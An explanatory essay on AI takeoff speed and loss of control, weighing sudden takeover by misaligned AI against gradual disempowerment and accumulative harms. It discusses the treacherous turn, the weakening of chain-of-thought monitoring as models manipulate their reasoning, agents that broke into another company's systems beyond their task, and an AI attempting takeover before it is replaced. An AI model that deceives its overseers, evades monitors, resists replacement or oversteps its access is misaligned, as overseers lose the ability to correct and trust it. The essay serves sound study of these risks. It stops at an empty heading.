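# Fast, irreversible AI takeoff as a priority among AI risks

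## What takeoff speed, loss of control and irreversibility mean

A fast, irreversible AI takeoff is a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days to months, and people permanently lose control of them. Some researchers think preventing it deserves more effort than addressing any other AI problem, including fraud, surveillance, job losses, AI-assisted weapons and a more gradual loss of human power. Others would put several of those problems first. The disagreement matters because researchers, money and political attention are limited, and work on one danger often does little to reduce the others.

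People who debate AI takeoff often use the same terms differently. Two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to call the takeoff "fast", and "loss of control" can mean anything from a chatbot ignoring a rule to human extinction.

### Takeoff and its speed

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that roughly matches humans across most tasks to AI that far exceeds them. In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, described its speed by the time between those two points. A fast takeoff lasts days, weeks or months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. They also allowed for a different endpoint, when AI does almost all economically productive work.

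The cut-offs are conventions that vary between writers. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI progress, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom but fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's scale suits policy questions better, because a government that needs a year to pass a law would be too late whether takeoff took six days or six months.

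Pace is different from *discontinuity*, which is a jump in progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. If a score has been rising by 10 points a year and a new system adds 50 points overnight, the jump is worth five years. Reducing Suffering's *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends* gives aircraft as a historical example of sudden improvement, but its author knows of no similarly sharp jump in computers or the world economy.

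A takeoff can be fast without any sudden jump. If the research output of AI systems doubled smoothly every week, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks. AI could also leap suddenly to human level and then improve slowly for years. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, therefore treats speed and continuity as separate dimensions in its textbook. It uses jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safety training, to illustrate why speed matters. Developers now find these weaknesses and patch them in the next version, but in a fast takeoff a system might become too powerful to modify safely before the patch was ready.

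Smooth progress can outrun safeguards too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this with a simple gap,

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

where $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for AI capability and $C_{\text{control}}$ for the capacity to control it, both on one fixed scale. The gap grows whenever the first term rises faster than the second, jump or no jump. But a growing gap can still be a small one, and safeguards that start with a wide margin may stay adequate for a long time. So the inequality alone can't tell anyone that control will fail.

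Takeoff speed is separate from how soon takeoff begins, which people in the field call "timelines". A takeoff could begin next year and last a decade, or begin in 2060 and finish within a week.

### From Good to Christiano

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

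Good's argument left open who would own such machines and whether anyone else could keep up. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve its system so quickly that it overtook everyone else. Hanson expected many smaller innovations spread across many firms, with no project pulling far ahead.

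Ten years later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that gradual change was more likely. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already transforming the world. To make the disagreement testable, he proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% growth, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even a slow takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval.

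When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated that essay in 2021, they disagreed partly about onset. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, by which he meant sooner relative to superintelligence. Yudkowsky found the phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come further from the present. In his own main scenario, the economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds, so there is no four-year doubling first.

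His scenario is fast by either definition. Other scenarios are harder to classify, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main definition measures how long a change in AI's abilities takes, while Christiano's test measures AI's effect on the economy. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* calls the first capabilities takeoff speed and the second impact takeoff speed.

The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case in which a takeoff counts as slow but could look fast. AI improves over years but remains a tiny part of the economy until shortly before it dominates. A reply beneath the post, evidently by Christiano, gives the arithmetic for the simplest version, where AI output just adds to human output. If human output starts at 1 and AI output triples every year, total output rises from about 1.01 to 2 in the four years before AI matches human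 output, and ordinary growth in the human part carries it past a full doubling. In the next year AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4, which is the first one-year doubling. This takeoff only just counts as slow, because the four-year doubling is barely complete when the one-year doubling begins.

Suppose instead that AI output grows tenfold a year. The first one-year doubling of the world economy then starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and AI has added about 12% to the world economy over the preceding four years. The takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. But the underlying systems may have taken five years to get from human level to far beyond it, with few copies running at first and most firms slow to use them. In that case, the takeoff is slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main definition.

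The opposite mismatch is also possible. Weaker AI might double world output over four years before anyone has a system that matches people across most tasks, and that system's successors might then far surpass human abilities in a few weeks.

The same reply shows why the choice of test matters. Its writer had raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by the economic test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, almost all of it in worlds close to the dividing line. Over the same period, his probability of something like a sudden leap had fallen below 10%, so someone who heard only that he now found "fast takeoff" more likely would have misunderstood him.

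*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, suggests that takeoff may be better described as a series of large changes across science and technology than as a single step. It leaves open whether the transformation would take months or decades.

### Losing control

Good's condition was that the machine stay docile. Definitions of *loss of control* cover what happens if it doesn't, or if people can no longer check whether it does. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants could comment on, describes loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. This includes cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals.

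The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control slightly differently, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Its chapter on loss of control focuses on active loss, which would require AI systems that are capable enough, tend to use their capabilities against human control, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. The report discusses passive loss through over-reliance mainly under risks to human autonomy.

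Whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible matters a great deal for deciding what to work on first. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme on this distinction. If regaining control is extremely costly, people need plans for containment and recovery, the most drastic of which involve shutting down power grids and accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something worse. If it is impossible, only prevention can help. An outcome is *irreversible* in this second case, when people could not correct it later by any means then available. A disaster can kill a great many people and still be reversible in this sense. An irreversible outcome need not be extinction, since Gruetzemacher also counts futures in which humanity survives on the margins indefinitely.

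"No clear path" is weaker than "impossible", because a path may exist that nobody has yet found. Which paths exist also depends partly on preparation. Gruetzemacher argues, for example, that physical shutdown controls on energy infrastructure could make recovery possible in some scenarios, though extremely costly. If he is right, forecasts of AI capability aren't enough to predict whether a loss of control would be irreversible.

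Some definitions of loss of control don't require it to be permanent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could be temporary. Because definitions vary, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade scenarios in *The Loss of Control Playbook* by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Their mildest grade, "deviation", covers events that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". Its loosest usage includes a chatbot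 getting round a guardrail.

These definitions all concern whether people control the AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start instead from whether people control their own lives. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry. By this definition, enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, AI systems could wreck the food supply through a chain of errors, with neither people nor AI in control of the result.

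This definition covers something the standard ones can miss, since people ultimately care about food, safety and a say in their future, but it also makes the category very wide. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense can come from AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for it has existed for a long time. Anyone who adopts their definition therefore needs a separate argument about scale and permanence before giving any particular loss priority.

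### Speed without permanence, and permanence without speed

Much of the writing on takeoff treats "sudden" and "permanent" as a pair, but either can occur without the other.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Interacting AI agents fail faster than people can follow, and an automatic circuit breaker halts them (adapted from Gruetzemacher) | Growth stays on trend until an AI kills everyone within seconds (Yudkowsky's scenario in his debate with Christiano) |
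| **Slow** | Staff come to over-rely on AI over several years; their employer notices through "reliance drills" and retrains them (adapted from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Economy, culture and state gradually stop serving human preferences, and people can no longer change course (gradual disempowerment, which Chin and colleagues summarise) |

The fast, reversible example is a fast failure, not a takeoff. A fast takeoff could belong in the same cell if the systems still depended on data centres that people could switch off.

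The table's slow, irreversible cell is open to dispute. Gruetzemacher lists gradual disempowerment among the extremely costly scenarios, where recovery remains possible, but the 2025 paper that introduced the term warned that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. The table also doesn't show how often speed and irreversibility occur together. They may well be correlated, for instance because a fast takeoff leaves less time to notice and repair mistakes.

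Even a danger that is certainly permanent is not automatically the top priority. People who compare causes usually consider how much better things would be if the problem went away entirely (*importance*), how much progress an additional unit of effort would make (*tractability*), and how little effort the problem receives relative to its size (*neglectedness*). Permanence mostly raises importance. Speed can affect neglectedness, because a slow takeoff would give many more people time to join the work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs for roughly this reason.

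## The case for putting sudden, permanent loss of control first

The people who would put a sudden, permanent loss of control ahead of other AI risks rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Assembled from several of them, it goes like this:

1. AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research.
2. They may then fit years of progress into months.
3. Alignment methods are not ready for the systems that would result. (*Alignment* is the work of getting AI to pursue the goals and values people intend.)
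4. If people lose control of those systems, they cannot regain it.
5. Companies and governments are doing too little about this.
6. So an extra researcher or an extra million dollars should go here before it goes to other AI risks.

The first five statements establish the sixth only if the problem is tractable enough that extra work on it would achieve more than the same work elsewhere.

### A decade of progress in six months

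In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He led alignment research at the company until 2021 and had since advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). In a statement explaining his decision, he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His reasons concerned the speed of AI research and how developers train their systems.

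The first reason is that AI might soon accelerate its own development. OpenAI predicts that AI might be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months, while Christiano gives a vaguer forecast of several months to several years. After that point, any improvement in training or algorithms also produces more and better AI researchers, which go on to find the next improvement. This loop could weaken because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and because testing ideas takes computing power, which better algorithms can use more efficiently but can't increase. Christiano calls the existing evidence very uncertain, but thinks it suggests the loop might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles.

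If it is, he thinks six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nine years since the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. That would be at least eighteen times the average pace over those years. He believes the result would be superintelligent AI.

A few days before the appointment, OpenAI's chief scientist had published a similar expectation in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that internal results led him to strongly expect that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, where AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He expects capability to jump at least as much in the next few years as in the last three. He gives no multiple or date, and outsiders can't check the internal results. His own company is also working towards recursive self-improvement, which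 he sees as the only way to stay at the frontier. *The Problem*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also treats a quick transition from human-level AI to superintelligence as likely.

AI research won't be fully automated soon if some part of it still needs people. An AI might write code and run experiments faster than any team but remain poor at choosing which questions are worth asking. Progress would then be limited by how fast people could choose them. Even fully automated research would not compress years of progress into months if diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power weakened the feedback loop enough. Each round of improvement would then be smaller than the last, and progress would return towards an ordinary rate.

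Christiano used to be the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. In 2018 he listed recursive self-improvement as one of the arguments for a fast takeoff, and replied that before a powerful AI arrived, a cruder one would already be improving itself more slowly. He added that he didn't feel he really understood the fast-takeoff view.

By 2026 he was taking a faster takeoff seriously and thought it might come sooner. He still hasn't adopted Yudkowsky's picture of takeoff, because the loop he described in 2026 is smooth, with no sudden leap from one system to the next. By his own economic test, an explosion in the next three years would count as a fast takeoff if it went on to double world output within a year. He had already come to think that outcome more likely before 2026. In his 2026 statement, he said only that an explosion might happen, not that it probably would.

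### Why alignment might not be ready

Christiano's second reason concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an AI agent for good results so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. An agent trained to get as much reward as it can might pursue unintended goals that went along with reward in training. It has long seemed possible in theory that such an agent would undermine human control, seek power and resources, and cover its tracks. Christiano thinks recent incidents suggest that the possibility is more than theoretical. An intelligence explosion would make alignment technically harder and quickly increase the harm from getting it wrong.

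Pachocki distinguishes *goal alignment*, whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal someone has set it, from *value alignment*, whether it keeps to good principles when instructions are unclear or the situation is new. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. He finds a weakness in each of the two main ways developers train for aligned behaviour.

One way to train an agent to behave well is to score its actions against a written specification and reward it for complying. Pachocki says this works very well in the average case but depends on which situations the training covered. When OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but did things outside their task and against the spirit of their training. The other way is to shape the data a model learns from, so that it generalises from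 examples of good conduct. But if developers then train the model hard on very difficult objectives, it can learn to adjust its well-meaning reasoning to fit the objective.

These weaknesses would be less worrying if developers could reliably see when training had failed. OpenAI's main method is to read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries never to reward or penalise that reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less dependable, according to OpenAI's evaluations. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it out. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well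 enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

This is strong evidence that the methods have gaps, since it comes from someone with access to the models and a commercial reason to play the gaps down. It is weaker evidence that the gaps will remain when they matter most. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. He hopes that monitors with access to a network's internal workings can make up for some of what no longer appears in the chain of thought.

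The premise would be false if alignment turned out to be easier than Christiano and Pachocki fear, or if it kept pace with capability. It might keep pace if automated researchers sped up alignment work as much as everything else. Pachocki notes that past advances in alignment have usually been tied to general progress in AI, and he wants to direct automated research at the problem. But people would need a way to tell whether the automated researchers were trustworthy, and checking their work takes time that a fast takeoff might not allow.

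### Why lost control might stay lost

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff is more likely to give one project a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Whether anyone gets one depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and the next. If the leader is six months ahead and takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader finishes before any rival begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the rivals go through most of it at the same time, and possibly nobody pulls far enough ahead. The AI itself, instead of the people who built it, could hold the advantage and prevent anyone from ever taking it away.

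Bostrom also described a scenario he called the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI has goals that conflict with its developers' and understands its own situation. While it is weak, it does better by cooperating, because open misbehaviour would get it shut down or retrained. Once it is strong enough to win, it has no further reason to cooperate. Until then, it may pass every behavioural test that a well-aligned system would pass.

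Improvements in AI's behaviour could even mislead people. Bostrom imagined a period in which smarter AI was safer, with self-driving cars, for example, crashing less as they improved. People would reasonably conclude that greater intelligence makes AI safer, and might keep believing this after greater intelligence had begun to make AI more dangerous.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave the argument a different form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They see the central difficulty as a gap between "before", when AI is neither powerful enough to kill everyone nor capable enough to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed.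 Developers have to do all their testing before, and the results have to hold after. Adler, reviewing the book, compares this to a science with a one-strike rule. In most dangerous fields, when people die in a failed experiment, their colleagues can learn from it, but here no colleagues would be left.

A commenter on the forum post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes an illustration from the book's online supplement. Suppose you were thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, and you first made him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abused his power. The townspeople could still beat him up, so the trial would tell you little about what he'd do with an army.

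Developers could try to simulate a real opportunity for an AI to take control, but they would need a theory of how AI minds work to judge whether the simulation was close enough, and nobody could fully test that theory in advance. If the AI then built smarter successors, findings about the first system might not apply to them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but only when they understand very well what they are doing.

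Yudkowsky and Soares's version assumes less than Bostrom's. His treacherous turn requires an AI that deliberately hides its goals, while theirs also covers an AI that is harmless when weak and changes once it has new options. Their version doesn't require a fast takeoff either, because however slowly AI becomes powerful enough to take over, people will still have to rely on methods that haven't been tested on AI that powerful. If progress were gradual, much of Bostrom's case for a single dominant winner would no longer hold, but Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for expecting the loss of control to be permanent would still apply.

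Both versions fail if a misaligned AI could try to take over and lose. It might still depend on power stations and data centres that people controlled, or other AI systems might help to contain it. According to a Lawfare review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, how hard alignment is, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Christiano's wording is more cautious than Yudkowsky and Soares's. He expects permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says that most people *could* then die.

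### From a serious danger to the first priority

Christiano estimated the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs that roughly convey how big he thinks the problem is, and he doesn't claim to have a model that would produce precise or stable estimates.

Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the yearly risk rises. A steady 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so reaching 15% requires about 6% a year in the second and third years. Given his caveat, the exact difference doesn't mean much, but a rising risk fits his forecast of when automation might arrive.

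The 2026 figure is harder to compare with his older numbers because it covers only three years. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% with no deadline, and said that his estimates varied from day to day. Either he now expects most of that earlier risk to fall before late 2029, or his total estimate has risen. His statement includes no long-run figure that would show which.

An estimate of 15% is also compatible with thinking that each step of the argument is more likely than not. If someone gave each of the first four premises a 62% chance, assuming the ones before it held, the chance that all four held would be about 15%. These aren't Christiano's numbers, but they show why the catastrophe being unlikely doesn't refute him. A 15% risk can also be too high to accept, as most people would find it if it were the chance of their plane crashing.

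Christiano says the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thinks doing so would take domestic and international coordination, but that developers can do a lot alone by improving their safeguards, slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence about risk and working towards common standards. He says his joining OpenAI's board is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

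If companies and governments did these things, the claim that too little effort goes into this problem would no longer be true. An extra researcher might then make less difference, even if the danger were still large.

The last step in the argument, from calling this a serious danger to putting it first, has the least support. Christiano and Pachocki argue that the problem is urgent, and Pachocki calls work on it by far the most urgent of OpenAI's three main aims, ahead of spreading the benefits of AI and giving everyone a personal AGI. Neither compares an extra year of work on it with an extra year of work on another AI risk, such as AI-enabled surveillance. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make this kind of comparison in their argument about how few people would have time to join the work, but they compare only fast and slow takeoffs.

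Someone can also take an intelligence explosion very seriously and spread effort across many risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, treats AI takeover as one challenge among many. Others include new weapons, the rights of digital beings, and a takeover by whichever people control superintelligence. If an explosion would bring all of these at once, the first three premises support preparing for all of them. Prioritising takeover by misaligned AI requires a further argument that it is more likely, more permanent or easier to prevent than the rest.

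Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against other AI, for instance by finding and fixing security holes in critical systems. He doesn't think this excuses recklessness. But because of this argument, people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether a particular training run increases or reduces it.

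### Whether weaker systems would fail first

Perhaps the most natural objection is that AI won't go from harmless to unstoppable without failing visibly along the way. An alignment researcher in the discussion of the *non-review* developed it by extending the story of Bob to many Bobs. Early ones would do an intern's work, later ones would manage teams, and eventually one might run a town and then a province. For the last Bob to come as a surprise, every earlier one would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. The researcher finds this very unlikely and expects increasingly large failures, with people learning something from each. If humanity still ended badly, it would be because people had "many shots and missed them all".

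In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first "critical" try, but denied that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. The AI incidents of 2026 give his view some support, because they were visible failures by systems too weak to take over, and by September both he and Pachocki were drawing lessons from them.

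A defender of the book in the same discussion accepted that people can learn from earlier cases, but replied that the lessons may not carry over, because trying to take over only becomes a serious strategy for an AI once it could work. Developers might study jailbreaks and small deceptions for years and still have no direct evidence about that situation. Even if they fixed every instance of scheming they could see, missing one in a system capable of takeover would be enough for disaster. The researcher answered that each generation of AI will differ only a little from the last, so developers won't have to go straight from studying jailbreaks to preventing world domination, and that people would notice a growing tendency to deceive well before superintelligence.

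Whether people get a warning depends largely on how patient a misaligned AI would be. A tendency that grows gradually should become visible gradually if the AI acts on it, but an AI that waits until it can win would show no sign of it beforehand, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Waiting is risky for the AI, though, as another commenter conceded. An AI that expects its developers to replace it with a stronger one might try to take control even with a 10% chance of success, because it won't get a better opportunity. A failed attempt would warn people, but they might get no such warning from an AI that expected its successors to share its goals.

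Another reply is that people may get warnings and fail to use them. *Will there be warning shots?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's companion website, argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. Small failures may look harmless and soon become old news. A large disaster would almost certainly come from a weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might call for faster work on AI that defends against pandemics.

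In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, the same website uses the *Titan* submersible as an example. Its operator, OceanGate, had fitted sensors to monitor the hull. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated it as an emergency, and a few more deep dives went well. In June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares take this to show that measurements are little use without a theory of what they mean. But OceanGate had fired its own director of marine operations after he warned that monitoring wouldn't be enough, and outside experts had written to the company with similar fears. So the example illustrates at least as well how people ignore a danger that others can already see.

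A fast takeoff makes the lessons from weaker systems harder to use, even if people read them correctly. At eighteen times the pace of recent years, a failure that would have come a year before the real danger comes less than three weeks before it. That may be long enough to notice the problem, but hardly long enough to find the cause, design a fix, test it and persuade competitors to adopt it. It is therefore much more reasonable to hope to learn from weaker systems in a slow takeoff, and people who reject the idea that progress will speed up this much have good grounds for relying on that hope.

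*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the old assumption of no meaningful warnings now looks weaker, partly because AI capabilities have turned out to be so uneven. Its author says almost nobody is working out what to do when a warning comes, and thinks preparing for ambiguous ones could be especially valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against waiting for a clear warning, but they agree that governments will make good use of one only if people in them have prepared.

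## The case for weighing slower and human-led routes to permanent harm

In *What failure looks like* (2019), seven years before he warned of a near-term loss of control, Paul Christiano argued that sudden disempowerment was unlikely and described a slower way for AI to go badly wrong. He expected machine learning to make people better at getting whatever they can measure, which often differs from what they want. For instance, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than actual crimes. He thought a whole society pursuing such easy measures could result in a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He also thought training might produce systems that try to expand their own influence, so a slow decline could still end in a sudden breakdown.

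Several researchers have since described slower routes to permanent harm, and human-led ones, in more detail. They accept that permanent outcomes deserve the most attention but deny that a sudden AI takeover is the only way to reach one. If they are right, someone who cares most about preventing permanent harm still has to divide effort among several dangers.

### Many small harms and one trigger

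People who write about AI risk usually treat fraud, disinformation, surveillance and job losses as separate from existential risk, which is the possibility of human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that enough of these smaller harms could add up to an existential one.

She calls the familiar picture *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt, enormous event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects. *Accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller, connected disruptions. Each leaves society a little less able to absorb the next, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

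She compares them using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. She follows a disturbance from its source, through the connections that spread it and the feedback that amplifies it, to a threshold where the whole system changes state. In a decisive catastrophe, the single source is a superintelligence that can reach nearly everything, and the computing power it acquires helps it acquire more. In an accumulative catastrophe, many separate AI systems each damage the part of society they touch, and these harms interact. The systems need not cooperate, share a goal or be especially powerful.

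Kasirzadeh sets her worked example in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves in response. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% hold more than 70% of the world's wealth. The global economy has split into a US-led bloc and a China-centred one.

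Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services, and financial markets, already destabilised by AI-driven manipulation, collapse. People riot, and order is harder to restore because years of disinformation have left them distrustful of one another and the authorities. AI systems that had made only minor errors make worse ones in the turmoil, and the failures spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may not recover.

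The cyberattack in the story is catastrophic because society had already been damaged over the preceding fifteen years. In a healthier society, the same attack would have caused terrible disruption for a week or a month. Someone who had spent those fifteen years looking only for power-seeking AI would have missed the earlier damage.

The weakest part of the scenario is the claim that the collapse could be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. But interconnection mainly explains why a collapse would spread, not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the pandemic was a global shock that societies got through. Kasirzadeh words the claim carefully, calling recovery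 in the scenario extremely challenging and treating irreversible collapse as a possibility.

For decisive risk, she recommends central controls modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. She would run both arrangements together. She also wants research on how social harms compound to get as much attention as research on superintelligence. Her argument doesn't quite support equal attention, because she doesn't estimate any probabilities. She says only that there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative route less plausible, and hopes that computer simulations will test it.

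### A world that no longer needs people

Important systems break in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas in *gradual disempowerment* they keep running but no longer serve people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups the two ideas together as gradual loss of control, but they call for different protection. For example, backup generators would help after Kasirzadeh's cyberattack, but they wouldn't help people whose work was no longer needed in the economy.

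In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another reason is that these institutions have always needed human work and thought to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

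Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the buyer has earned money too. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, money would mostly stop flowing to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

Firms would adopt AI even if nobody wanted this outcome. A company that insisted on human review of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Employers pay taxes on human workers and must follow safety rules for them, but few such taxes and rules apply to AI systems. Young people might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make employers more dependent on AI. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to more complex ones, but AI might be able to do those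 too.

Owning shares might not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. In the milder version of their scenario, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable.

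Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. That safeguard would weaken if AI systems wrote, spread and consumed much of the world's culture. A small early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight, but the pattern survives partly because models reproduce it easily.

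Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so can take less notice of their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might become like them. It would also need fewer police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and could use AI surveillance to stop protests before they began.

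The connections that let one part of society correct another, as when governments regulate markets or voters replace governments, can also spread damage. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence both policy and public attitudes. Attempts at repair can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income. People would then rely on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. They would have given up political leverage to solve an economic problem, at a time when the government had its own reasons to automate.

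This process has no obvious moment to sound the alarm. Much of it would look like success, with a growing economy, less crime and more efficient public services. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by economists, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete, so someone watching wages for a warning would be reassured for years. There would also be no enemy to confront, because every AI system might be doing what its owner asked. Aligning each system with its owner's intentions would therefore not be enough, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

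They don't estimate how likely this is, but the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, did in 2024. He gave a 50% chance that, after someone develops AGI, people would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after. He expects automated industries to become able to sustain one another without people, and then to kill people through pollution, resource depletion or war. This is one person's judgement, but it shows that a "gradual" route could take as little as ten years.

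### Many problems in one decade

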